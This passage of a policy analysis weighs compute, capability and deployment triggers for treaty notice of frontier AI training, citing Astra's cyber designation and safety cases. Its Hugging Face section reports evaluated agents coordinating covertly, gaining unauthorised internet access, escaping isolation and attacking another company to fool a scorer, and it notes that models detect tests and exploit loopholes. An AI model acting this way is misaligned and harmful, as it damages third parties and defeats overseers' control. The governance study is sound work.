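Nobody knows the true rate well. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as restated in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Anson Ho, who worked on both, gives a best guess of about ten times a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2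 to 50 times, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year by following the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

These estimates rest on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns against treating that gap as a monthly rate of progress, which would imply that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, each year.

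Some evidence also points to slower drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to methods that save more compute in larger runs, and puts the rate at about 2.1 times a year. If that is right, developers with small budgets benefit less from new methods than the headline figures suggest, and it will take longer before models trained below a threshold can have dangerous abilities. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and that the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23, a thousandth of the US threshold. Treaty drafters would be sensible to plan for a tenfold drift within one to two years, which is faster than most treaties can be amended.

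Meanwhile, the training compute of the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fixed threshold therefore covers more runs each year while missing more of the abilities it once caught. Changing the threshold cannot fix both problems. If a treaty started at 10^26 and efficiency tripled each year, the parties would have to lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 after a year to keep covering the same abilities. To keep covering only the largest runs, they would have to raise it to 5 × 10^26, fifteen times the lowered figure.

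Erben and colleagues would have the threshold track the largest runs and use other regulatory tools as abilities spread to smaller ones. This would help a country that wants time to prepare for a new ability, but would do little for one worried about the tenth company to build a model that can break into hospital networks, especially if that company works somewhere with weak oversight. But the threshold can only be lowered so far. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably stop working altogether if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

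### Ability that the count misses

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count, because most of the compute may go into producing attempts at a task. In AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, the search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because its results are useful mainly to the model in training. Scher and colleagues also treat reinforcement learning as training.

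Setting a date for notice is harder than settling definitions. A developer can add reinforcement learning to a finished model in stages, so the training run has no single start date. DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model after pre-training. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers that train continuously should give notice when they commit to a programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

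A better model does not always need a larger training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that OpenAI had concentrated on later-stage training of a smaller model, and that GPT-6 would probably return to the usual growth in compute. GPT-5 is a problem for rules that require notice only when a run is larger than all earlier ones, but less of a problem for a fixed threshold, which both models might exceed.

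Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can save far more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If the example run's model compressed as well, a copy would take 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, though frontier models may not compress as well. When the original developer does the distilling, other states have already had notice of the larger model. But they would get no notice from a company in a third country that collects outputs through a public interface and never carries out a notifiable run of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so a rule that counted each run separately would rarely catch that either.

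Users can also get better results from a model by using more compute on each answer, a practice known as inference scaling. The system might reason for longer, or generate many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that, with inference scaling, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24, which would take the example cluster seven hours instead of 29 days. The paper finds no existing threshold regime that attaches duties to inference.

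*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. The score would describe a finished product better than training compute does, but it is a poor trigger for advance notice because the developer cannot know before training how much compute its customers will spend on each answer. The score would also drift as running a model gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on a test of advanced science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year among open-weight models (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8).

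### Ways to repair the trigger

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the criticism and propose making the threshold adjustable. Erben and colleagues discuss reviewing it twice a year and setting it at one-tenth of the largest known run, which would be 3.1 × 10^25 if the example run were the largest. They lean towards a permanent expert body that can act whenever the evidence changes, although they admit this leaves developers less certain about the rules for runs they have already planned.

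In an agreement between states, it is difficult to settle who may change the compute threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change it at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block changes to keep the threshold at a level that suited its own companies. An automatic formula would avoid that veto, but the parties would first have to agree on whether it should track the largest training runs or a fixed level of model capability.

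Another reply is to use compute only as an initial filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold to prompt closer scrutiny, not to measure danger. The EU does something similar. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold poses none. A treaty could require only a short notice for a planned run above the threshold, with further duties depending on what testers later found. False alarms would then place little burden on developers. This approach would not help with models below the threshold unless the treaty also gave someone the power to examine them.

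A treaty could also count all the compute that a developer uses in a year. The example cluster, running all year at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, of which the 90-day run accounts for only a quarter. An annual total would include discarded experiments, reinforcement learning, distillation and the staff's own use of the model, and the developer could not reduce it by splitting one run into several. But it would also include ordinary service to customers, and a large total does not identify a planned activity that a neighbour could ask to discuss. State A could better use the total to decide which companies must report their plans to it. Neither measure would catch a small company that distils someone else's model on rented chips, because its run and its annual total are both small.

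## Dangerous capability and deployment as triggers for notice

A treaty can also tie notice to what a model can do. Under a capability trigger, notice is due when tests show that a model has passed a defined level of danger, or forecasts predict that it will. One such level is the ability to attack well-defended computer systems by itself. This gives a neighbouring state more of the information it wants than a compute count does. The trigger would also cover a small distilled model as readily as a huge one, provided that somebody tested it.

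Developers already set such levels for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the usual design. A company sets an "enabling capability threshold", an ability that could lead to extreme harm if it released the model without more safeguards. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company decides whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. The threshold is a better trigger for notice than this later decision, because other states could comment on the safeguards before the company makes it.

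### How OpenAI designated Astra

OpenAI went through both steps in public with a model called Astra in August and September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

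After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to test the model with government agencies. On 18 August, it reported delays to training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there.

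Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In assessments led by human experts, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

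In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that first heard of Astra on 1 September was therefore too late to comment before OpenAI decided.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI made public | What a foreign government could not learn from it |
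|---|---|---|
| 7 August | An unreleased model might be Critical in cybersecurity, and some internal work had stopped | The test scores, the kinds of software at risk, the release date |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release had paused for two weeks, and the largest planned run was on hold | When the largest run would restart |
| 1 September | Astra met the threshold. The large run had restarted on 28 August. Release would come soon, with advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers | The exact release date, the identity of the testers, the details of the two new flaws |

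A foreign ministry reading these posts would have had 25 days' warning of the confirmed finding, but would not have learned that the training run had restarted until four days afterwards. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, relayed the designation on 4 September in *Preparing for Impact* (2026) and told technology organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. It could have given a more tentative warning four weeks earlier.

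The American government was in a better position. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that every major American frontier developer had agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate models before release. These arrangements are voluntary, and the United States, as the state of origin, has no duty to pass on what it learns from them.

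### Late and uneven findings

Capability findings come late. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the August results arrived, so the company had internal work to pause.

Lowering the standard of proof would allow somewhat earlier notice. If notice were due as soon as a developer could not rule out the dangerous level, OpenAI would have given it on 7 August. The company did something similar for biology in June 2025, when it described its preparations while its models were still approaching the relevant threshold. A lower standard would cause some false alarms, but the draft articles on transboundary harm already allow for these by covering activities with a low probability of disaster. Notice could come earlier still if it were based on forecasts, which a developer can make by extrapolating from smaller models or from a partly trained one. But abilities sometimes jump, as GPT-3's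 arithmetic did, and a forecast made just before a jump will be wrong.

Tests can also miss a danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Under a capability trigger, the absence of a notice would reassure other states. Results also depend on which version testers use. OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from the configuration for approved security specialists rather than the default one. A treaty would need to specify that tests use the least restricted version available to anyone, including staff.

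Companies also set different thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every member covers at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside human control. They differ in how they assess the likelihood of harm and in what they compare a model with. Some measure risk against a fixed historical standard, while others measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the models it was testing in July. If so, the fifth company to reach that level could truthfully report that its model added little risk, and a treaty based on marginal risk would not require it to give notice. But a neighbouring state might be more concerned about the fifth company than the first if the fifth had weaker security.

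Governments may be closer to a common list than companies are. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds the same four concerns across the major powers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It also describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, to combine a training compute band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Requiring both would keep the number of notices small, but it would bring back the marginal standard and leave out the distilled models that a capability trigger is supposed to catch.

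### A finding that nobody has to make

A capability trigger depends on someone deciding that a model has reached the specified capability threshold. A company that does not run the test, or stops at an inconclusive result, has nothing to report, so its government has nothing to pass on.

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for states that use autonomous systems in offensive cyber operations. They propose that the state notify its own legislature within 72 hours of authorisation, once it has determined internally that command responsibility for the system is established. They concede that an executive could escape the whole scheme by declining to make that determination, and that nothing in the notification requirement can prevent this. They therefore propose attaching the duty to the authorisation of the deployment,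 since the operation cannot go ahead without it.

The paper does not discuss private developers, but its remedy carries over to them fairly well. A treaty could require each party to authorise training runs or releases above a certain size, make test results a condition of authorisation, and attach notice to the authorisation. The developer could then avoid notice only by abandoning the project or breaking the law. Malik and colleagues also point to a Canadian statute under which a minister who keeps an ongoing operation from a review committee must give reasons, and can do so only until the operation ends. A treaty could similarly require a state to explain why it sent no capability notice for a large new model it considered harmless.

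The United States has no such authorisation to build on. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of cyber ability. A model that was dangerous only because it could help design pathogens would not be covered. Developers may volunteer access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

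If a government makes the finding, the developer no longer assesses its own model, which removes one conflict of interest. But the government can still decline to make the finding, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that the public did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. If a treaty relied on this designation, the other parties could not tell when the United States owed them a notice.

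### What counts as deployment

A deployment trigger is tied to the moment when people start to use a model. Public release is the simplest version because it has a date, everyone can see it, and a company can hardly avoid the duty to notify by denying that it has launched a product.

Limited release is harder to define. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and later to more security specialists, while the public got a more restricted version. If a treaty counted only general availability as release, outsiders could have the most dangerous version before anyone sent a notice. The American order avoids this problem by counting its 30 days back from the first release to trusted partners.

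Internal deployment can come even earlier. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff may use versions of a model that refuse no requests, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer could do. Outsiders see none of the usual signs of a new product, such as user reports or press coverage.

According to Kwon and Casper, existing and proposed laws treat internal use unevenly. The EU's AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. California and New York cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforceable only once a company released a system externally.

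A single notice would also soon be out of date, because a company can keep adjusting an internal model for months without producing a new version. A treaty could require notice when staff first use a new model for real work, followed by regular updates. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such periodic reports to regulators.

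### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' cyber abilities. Both companies are American, so the case offers little guidance on what one state owes another, but it is a good test of triggers for notice because the harm came from models under evaluation.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that the company never intended to release. In May, during the model's training, agents (copies of a model that work through tasks by themselves) began leaving messages for one another. On 26 May, an agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not given it. An internal team noticed some of this activity that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know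 how significant the activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the company's technical report as describing several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on about 8 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July and widened their access the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, when OpenAI had not yet come forward. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later. It made its role public on 21 July, 56 days after the first unintended internet access (OpenAI, 2026).

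For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

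A treaty that required notice only before release would not have covered the main model. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a release notice for Sol would have described the customer version, which has protections that OpenAI had left off in these tests. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

An internal deployment trigger might have failed too. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, in which a system does useful work, from development, and a model under test is arguably still in development. A rule about internet access during tests would also have missed the case if it depended on the developer's intentions, because OpenAI believed it had cut these agents off. They got out through a shared service that had its own connection. A workable rule would require notice before a developer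 first lets a model of a given capability run code or use tools on any system that connects to an outside network, even indirectly.

Companies can apply a category like that. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

Developers run tests constantly, so a treaty would have to require one notice per testing programme rather than per test. Such a notice in early July could not have named Hugging Face as a target, because nobody had chosen a target. Foreign security teams might have learned from it whom to call about strange traffic, which would help a victim that did not know who was attacking it. But OpenAI did not know either until 20 July, and better monitoring would have helped more. The company estimates that its current monitoring system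 would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

### Combining the three triggers

| | Planned compute | Tested capability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Longest: notice can precede training | Medium: notice has to wait for a model to test, unless it rests on a forecast | Shortest for public release, longer for internal use or tests with tools |
| Accuracy | Low: shows only that a model is likely to be powerful | Highest, if the tests work | Low: shows who can use a model, not what it can do |
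| Ease of checking | Fairly easy, because large runs need large facilities | Hard without access to the model | Easy for public release, hard inside a company |
| Ease of avoidance | Hard for a very large run, easy through distillation | Easy if the developer or its government decides whether to test | Hard for public release, easy for internal use if the terms are vague |

The triggers mostly have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use them in stages. Planned compute would trigger a short early notice, a capability finding would trigger a fuller assessment, and deployment would trigger a final notice of any changes. The dates below are illustrative.

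In the example run, the developer plans to use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, states A and B send a short notice 14 days before training starts. The notice gives the planned compute, the dates, and the developer's plan to test the model with tools during training.

The developer first tests the partly trained model on day 45, after about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds nothing alarming. Training ends on day 90. On day 95, after testing the finished model, the developer cannot rule out a dangerous level of cyber ability. If the treaty uses the 72-hour limit from Malik and colleagues, state A notifies other states by day 98 and starts a full assessment, with 52 days left before release. If the treaty instead required a confirmed finding, and confirmation took 25 days as it did with Astra, the notice would come by day 123, 27 days before release.

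When the final notice is due depends on how the treaty defines deployment. If the developer gives selected customers access on day 130, the notice has to go out before then, not just before the public release on day 150. Staff may want to use the model for real work on day 91, before the finished version has been tested. The treaty could make them wait for the test results, which would delay that use by four days.

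If the day 95 tests had found nothing, the other states would have received only the two short notices, and nobody would have had to prepare a full assessment. But the stages should not depend on one another, so a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model far below 10^26 FLOP should still have to report it, even if it gave no early notice. This rule would still miss dangerous abilities in small models that nobody tests, and catching those would mean requiring tests from many companies whose models are almost certainly harmless.

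## What to send: advance notices, safety cases and evaluation results

Two weeks before a training run begins, a government can tell its neighbours only what the developer plans to do and expects to get. Once there is a model to test, the government can also send test results and an argument that the remaining danger is acceptable.

### The notice before training

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things that a company could disclose before a frontier run:

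- when training should start and end
- how much compute it should use, in FLOP
- what the pre-training data contains, such as biological sequences, and how the company guards against data that someone has tampered with
- how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a danger threshold
- how the company will watch the model's progress, abilities and risks during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how much computing power it has in total
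- how the company protects its sites, staff and computer systems
- who will test the model, inside and outside the company, with what resources and for how long

Belfield starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to assess risks before and during training, to tell the public how they did so, and to share what they could not publish with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Belfield asks which information should be public and which should go only to trusted actors. He does not go as far as proposing that companies send the restricted information to a foreign ministry, and few companies would consider a rival power a trusted actor.

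Other countries would still get several of the benefits he describes. A government that knows when training will end can reserve time with its own testers, prepare its cyber defences and warn the police about new kinds of misuse. Knowing the cluster's energy source would help people estimate emissions, but it matters less to a country worried about cyberattacks.

Belfield also argues that the paperwork would be light because companies already hold all this information. They clearly know the dates and chips, but capability is harder to predict. He accepts that training can bring surprises, so he wants companies to explain how they will watch for them.

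A neighbouring state would need some information that Belfield's list leaves out, because a home government already knows it or has less use for it. An Espoo notice covers the coming decision and the time allowed for a reply, and must include whatever the state of origin knows about possible cross-border effects.

### Do the figures fit together?

Belfield suggests checking the dates, compute, data and predicted capability against one another. If they are consistent, a reader can have more confidence in all of them, and if not, the reader can ask about the discrepancies.

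In the example run, 100,000 chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The declared total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP implies 40% utilisation, well within the usual range of 20% to 60%. If the developer instead declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a threshold of 10^26, the implied utilisation would be 12%, and an official could ask why a company would pay for so many chips and use so little of their capacity.

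The data gives a second check, through the formula that multiplies parameters, tokens and six. If the notice declared 40 trillion tokens, the model would have about 1.3 trillion parameters in use:

3.1 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^12

If the notice declared only 2 trillion tokens, the same calculation would give 26 trillion parameters. The model would have 64 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but only about an eighth as much training data, which is far from the balance that scaling laws imply is best. The developer might have left most of its data out of the notice, or it might have an innocent explanation, such as training on the same data many times.

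Predicted capability is the hardest item to check. A better model can take less compute to train than a weaker one, as GPT-5 probably did, so an honest forecast can look too high for the declared compute. Reinforcement learning also does not fit the usual formula for estimating training compute, which assumes six operations per parameter for each training token.

A common measure of capability would help. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press, describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Scaling laws forecast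 perplexity fairly well, so a developer could include the expected value in a notice.

However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. For now, a foreign ministry could use perplexity for little more than comparing one developer's models with each other.

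None of these checks would catch a developer that misreported its figures consistently, for example by reporting half its actual chip count and half its actual compute.

### A specimen notice

The notice below is for the example run, and every entry is invented. "Restricted" information goes to the notified governments, which promise to keep it confidential. "Withheld" information stays with the developer or its home government. The last two rows add items missing from Belfield's list.

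| Item | Public | Restricted | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Training will take about three months | Day 0 to day 90, with release planned for day 150 | Launch and pricing plans |
| Compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, from 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation | Cost of the chips |
| Data | Text, code and images, with some biological sequences | 40 trillion tokens, 0.2% of them biological | Suppliers and contracts |
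| Expected capability | May approach the developer's threshold for cyberattacks | Forecast scores on named cyber tests | Training methods |
| Monitoring | Tests halfway through training | Tests on day 45, the results that would stop the run, and the tools the model will use in training | Alarm settings |
| Cluster | In state B, owned by a cloud company, powered by gas | Exact site and total computing power | Network layout |
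| Security | Meets the developer's published policy | Level 2 of 5 on the RAND scale | Known weaknesses |
| Planned testing | Two named outside groups, for six weeks | Each group's budget and access to the model | Test questions |
| Decision and reply | States A and B will decide whether training may start | Last date for comments | Nothing |
| Possible effects abroad | Attacks on widely used software may become easier | Kinds of software most at risk | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

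Belfield wants governments to weigh each item's commercial sensitivity against the public benefit, and he leaves open where each one belongs. Competitors could use exact dates and compute to work out a release date and a budget, but they could learn much less from rounded figures. He thinks companies have little reason to hide who will test a model, since they usually publish that afterwards.

Companies guard their data most closely, since a good dataset that nobody else has is an advantage. Belfield also mentions an allegation that some companies keep quiet about their data because disclosure could reveal copyrighted material and help people sue them. A treaty could protect companies' competitive advantage without helping them avoid copyright lawsuits.

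The cluster's location may not stay secret for long. Belfield points out that a cluster drawing one gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that its power supply is often visible from satellites. The example cluster is smaller, so it might still be worth restricting access to its exact location.

The security row contains information that a neighbour has good reason to want and the developer has equally good reason to keep from the public. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of protection for a model's parameters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, an earlier paper by Belfield, found in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. A neighbour that read "level 2" would therefore learn that criminals might steal the model.

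### What a safety case adds

A notice describes a plan but includes no argument that the plan is safe. In the same earlier paper, Belfield expects regulators to start with notices and later ask for a structured case that the training run is acceptably safe, as they do for nuclear power stations.

Engineers call this document a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training and fine-tuning as well as deployment. A full case contains many claims, each with its own support. One small claim for the example run might look like this:

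- **Claim:** During training, the model will not reach the public internet.
- **Argument:** Every connection out of the cluster passes through a gateway that blocks it, so the model would have to defeat a gateway.
- **Evidence:** A map of the network shows no other route. Testers had an earlier version of the model try to get out 1,000 times, and it failed every time.
- **Assumptions:** The map is complete, and the earlier version was as good at escaping as the finished model will be.

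If a model fails to escape in 1,000 independent test attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence that its chance of escape is below about 0.3% per attempt. If the model tried a million times during training, a rate just under that limit would still produce about 3,000 escapes on average. Testers would need roughly three million failed attempts in a row to show with the same confidence that a million attempts should produce fewer than one escape on average.

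The claim therefore depends mostly on the map's accuracy. A safety case for the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have included the same claim, based on a map that omitted the connection the agents used. But it would at least have given someone a map to question.

Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed in Venice in September 2024 that developers should have to write safety cases for models above set capability levels. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meetings, describes a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. In the version printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers should demonstrate a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable way. Supporting even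 one small claim can take three million tests without a failure, which suggests that developers are far from being able to produce the quantitative version.

### Safety cases and environmental assessments

A safety case covers most of the nine items that the Espoo Convention lists for an environmental impact assessment. But its purpose is to persuade officials that the danger is acceptable, whereas an assessment informs them of what a project might do.

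| Item in the Espoo Convention | Nearest part of a safety case | Possible entry for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | The system and its setting | A general-purpose model, trained in state B and released from state A |
| Reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead | None required | A smaller run, no biological data, a later release |
| The environment likely to be affected | The people and systems at risk, not necessarily by country | Hospitals in state C that use vulnerable software |
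| Possible impact and its size | The hazards | Theft of records, interrupted treatment |
| Measures to reduce harm | Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, early access for defenders |
| Methods, assumptions and data | Evidence and assumptions | Test design, versions tested |
| Gaps in knowledge | Assumptions and admitted doubts | Whether the model behaves differently when it notices a test |
| Plans for monitoring | Conditions that the developer must keep checking | Weekly reports on misuse after release |
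| A non-technical summary | None required | Two pages for ministers |

The omission of alternatives matters most for consultation. A developer can show that a model is acceptably safe without considering whether a smaller or later one would bring nearly the same benefit. But the affected state has no veto, so the best it can get is often an alternative the developer would accept. For instance, if the biological data adds little to the model's general ability, state C could ask the developer to leave it out.

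Safety cases cover residual risk, the danger that remains after the safeguards, better than the Convention does. The Convention doesn't list it as a separate item, although a reader can work it out from the possible impact and the measures against it. A safety case has to include a claim that the residual risk is acceptable, which raises the question of who decides what is acceptable. State A gains the jobs and tax revenue from the model, so it may accept a risk to hospital systems that state C, which gains neither, would reject.

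The Convention requires environmental assessors to report gaps in knowledge, but a developer that admits a gap weakens its own safety case, so it has a reason to present the gap as a harmless assumption. A treaty could call for a safety case with an annex on alternatives, effects in other countries and gaps in knowledge, and have someone other than the developer write the part on gaps.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

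OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines that would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls the full safety case a goal it is building towards and accepts that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The technical part of OpenAI's plan covers three kinds of protection. The first is training that does not reward bad behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that models often find risky shortcuts to a high score, so OpenAI wants staff and AI agents to check the training tasks and remove those that reward cheating. The second is containment. OpenAI would have its own models attack the sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which they train, and would keep records of agents'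 actions that nobody can alter. The third is a monitoring system that would alert a member of staff to misbehaviour and could pause the run automatically.

A foreign government would be at least as interested in who reviews the safety case and who can stop a run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI requires a member of another team to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and if someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

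The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, covers some of what they left out. The company says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access, which is close to the small claim above.

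In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full compliance would put developers far ahead of current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That rule would be easy to adopt and would help other states, because a list of blocked attempts shows what a model tends to do when it gets the chance.

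OpenAI's procedure does not mention foreign governments. The company promises to tell affected third parties about a serious incident as soon as possible and to publish its findings after the investigation. It does not have to show the safety case to anyone outside the company before the run. A treaty could adopt the contents of the safety case, but it would have to add a duty to send it.

### From a summary to recognition

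A government with test results can share them in several ways. The simplest is a summary, such as the refusal rate that OpenAI published for Astra. A summary is quick to read and discloses little, but the reader cannot tell how hard the testers tried.

A full report would explain the test method, because the method can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each independent attempt. If testers allow one attempt, they will report a success rate of 10%. If they allow ten, they will report 65%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Both figures are correct, but a ministry that received the first from state A and the second from state B might conclude that B's model was six times as dangerous as A's when the two were equally capable.

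Tools and instructions also affect evaluation results. A model that can run code and search the web will do better than one that can only answer questions, and testers who spend a month improving their instructions will get more out of a model than testers who spend a day. Any summary sent to another country should therefore include the following details, which would fit on one page: which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, and how many attempts and how much time it got.

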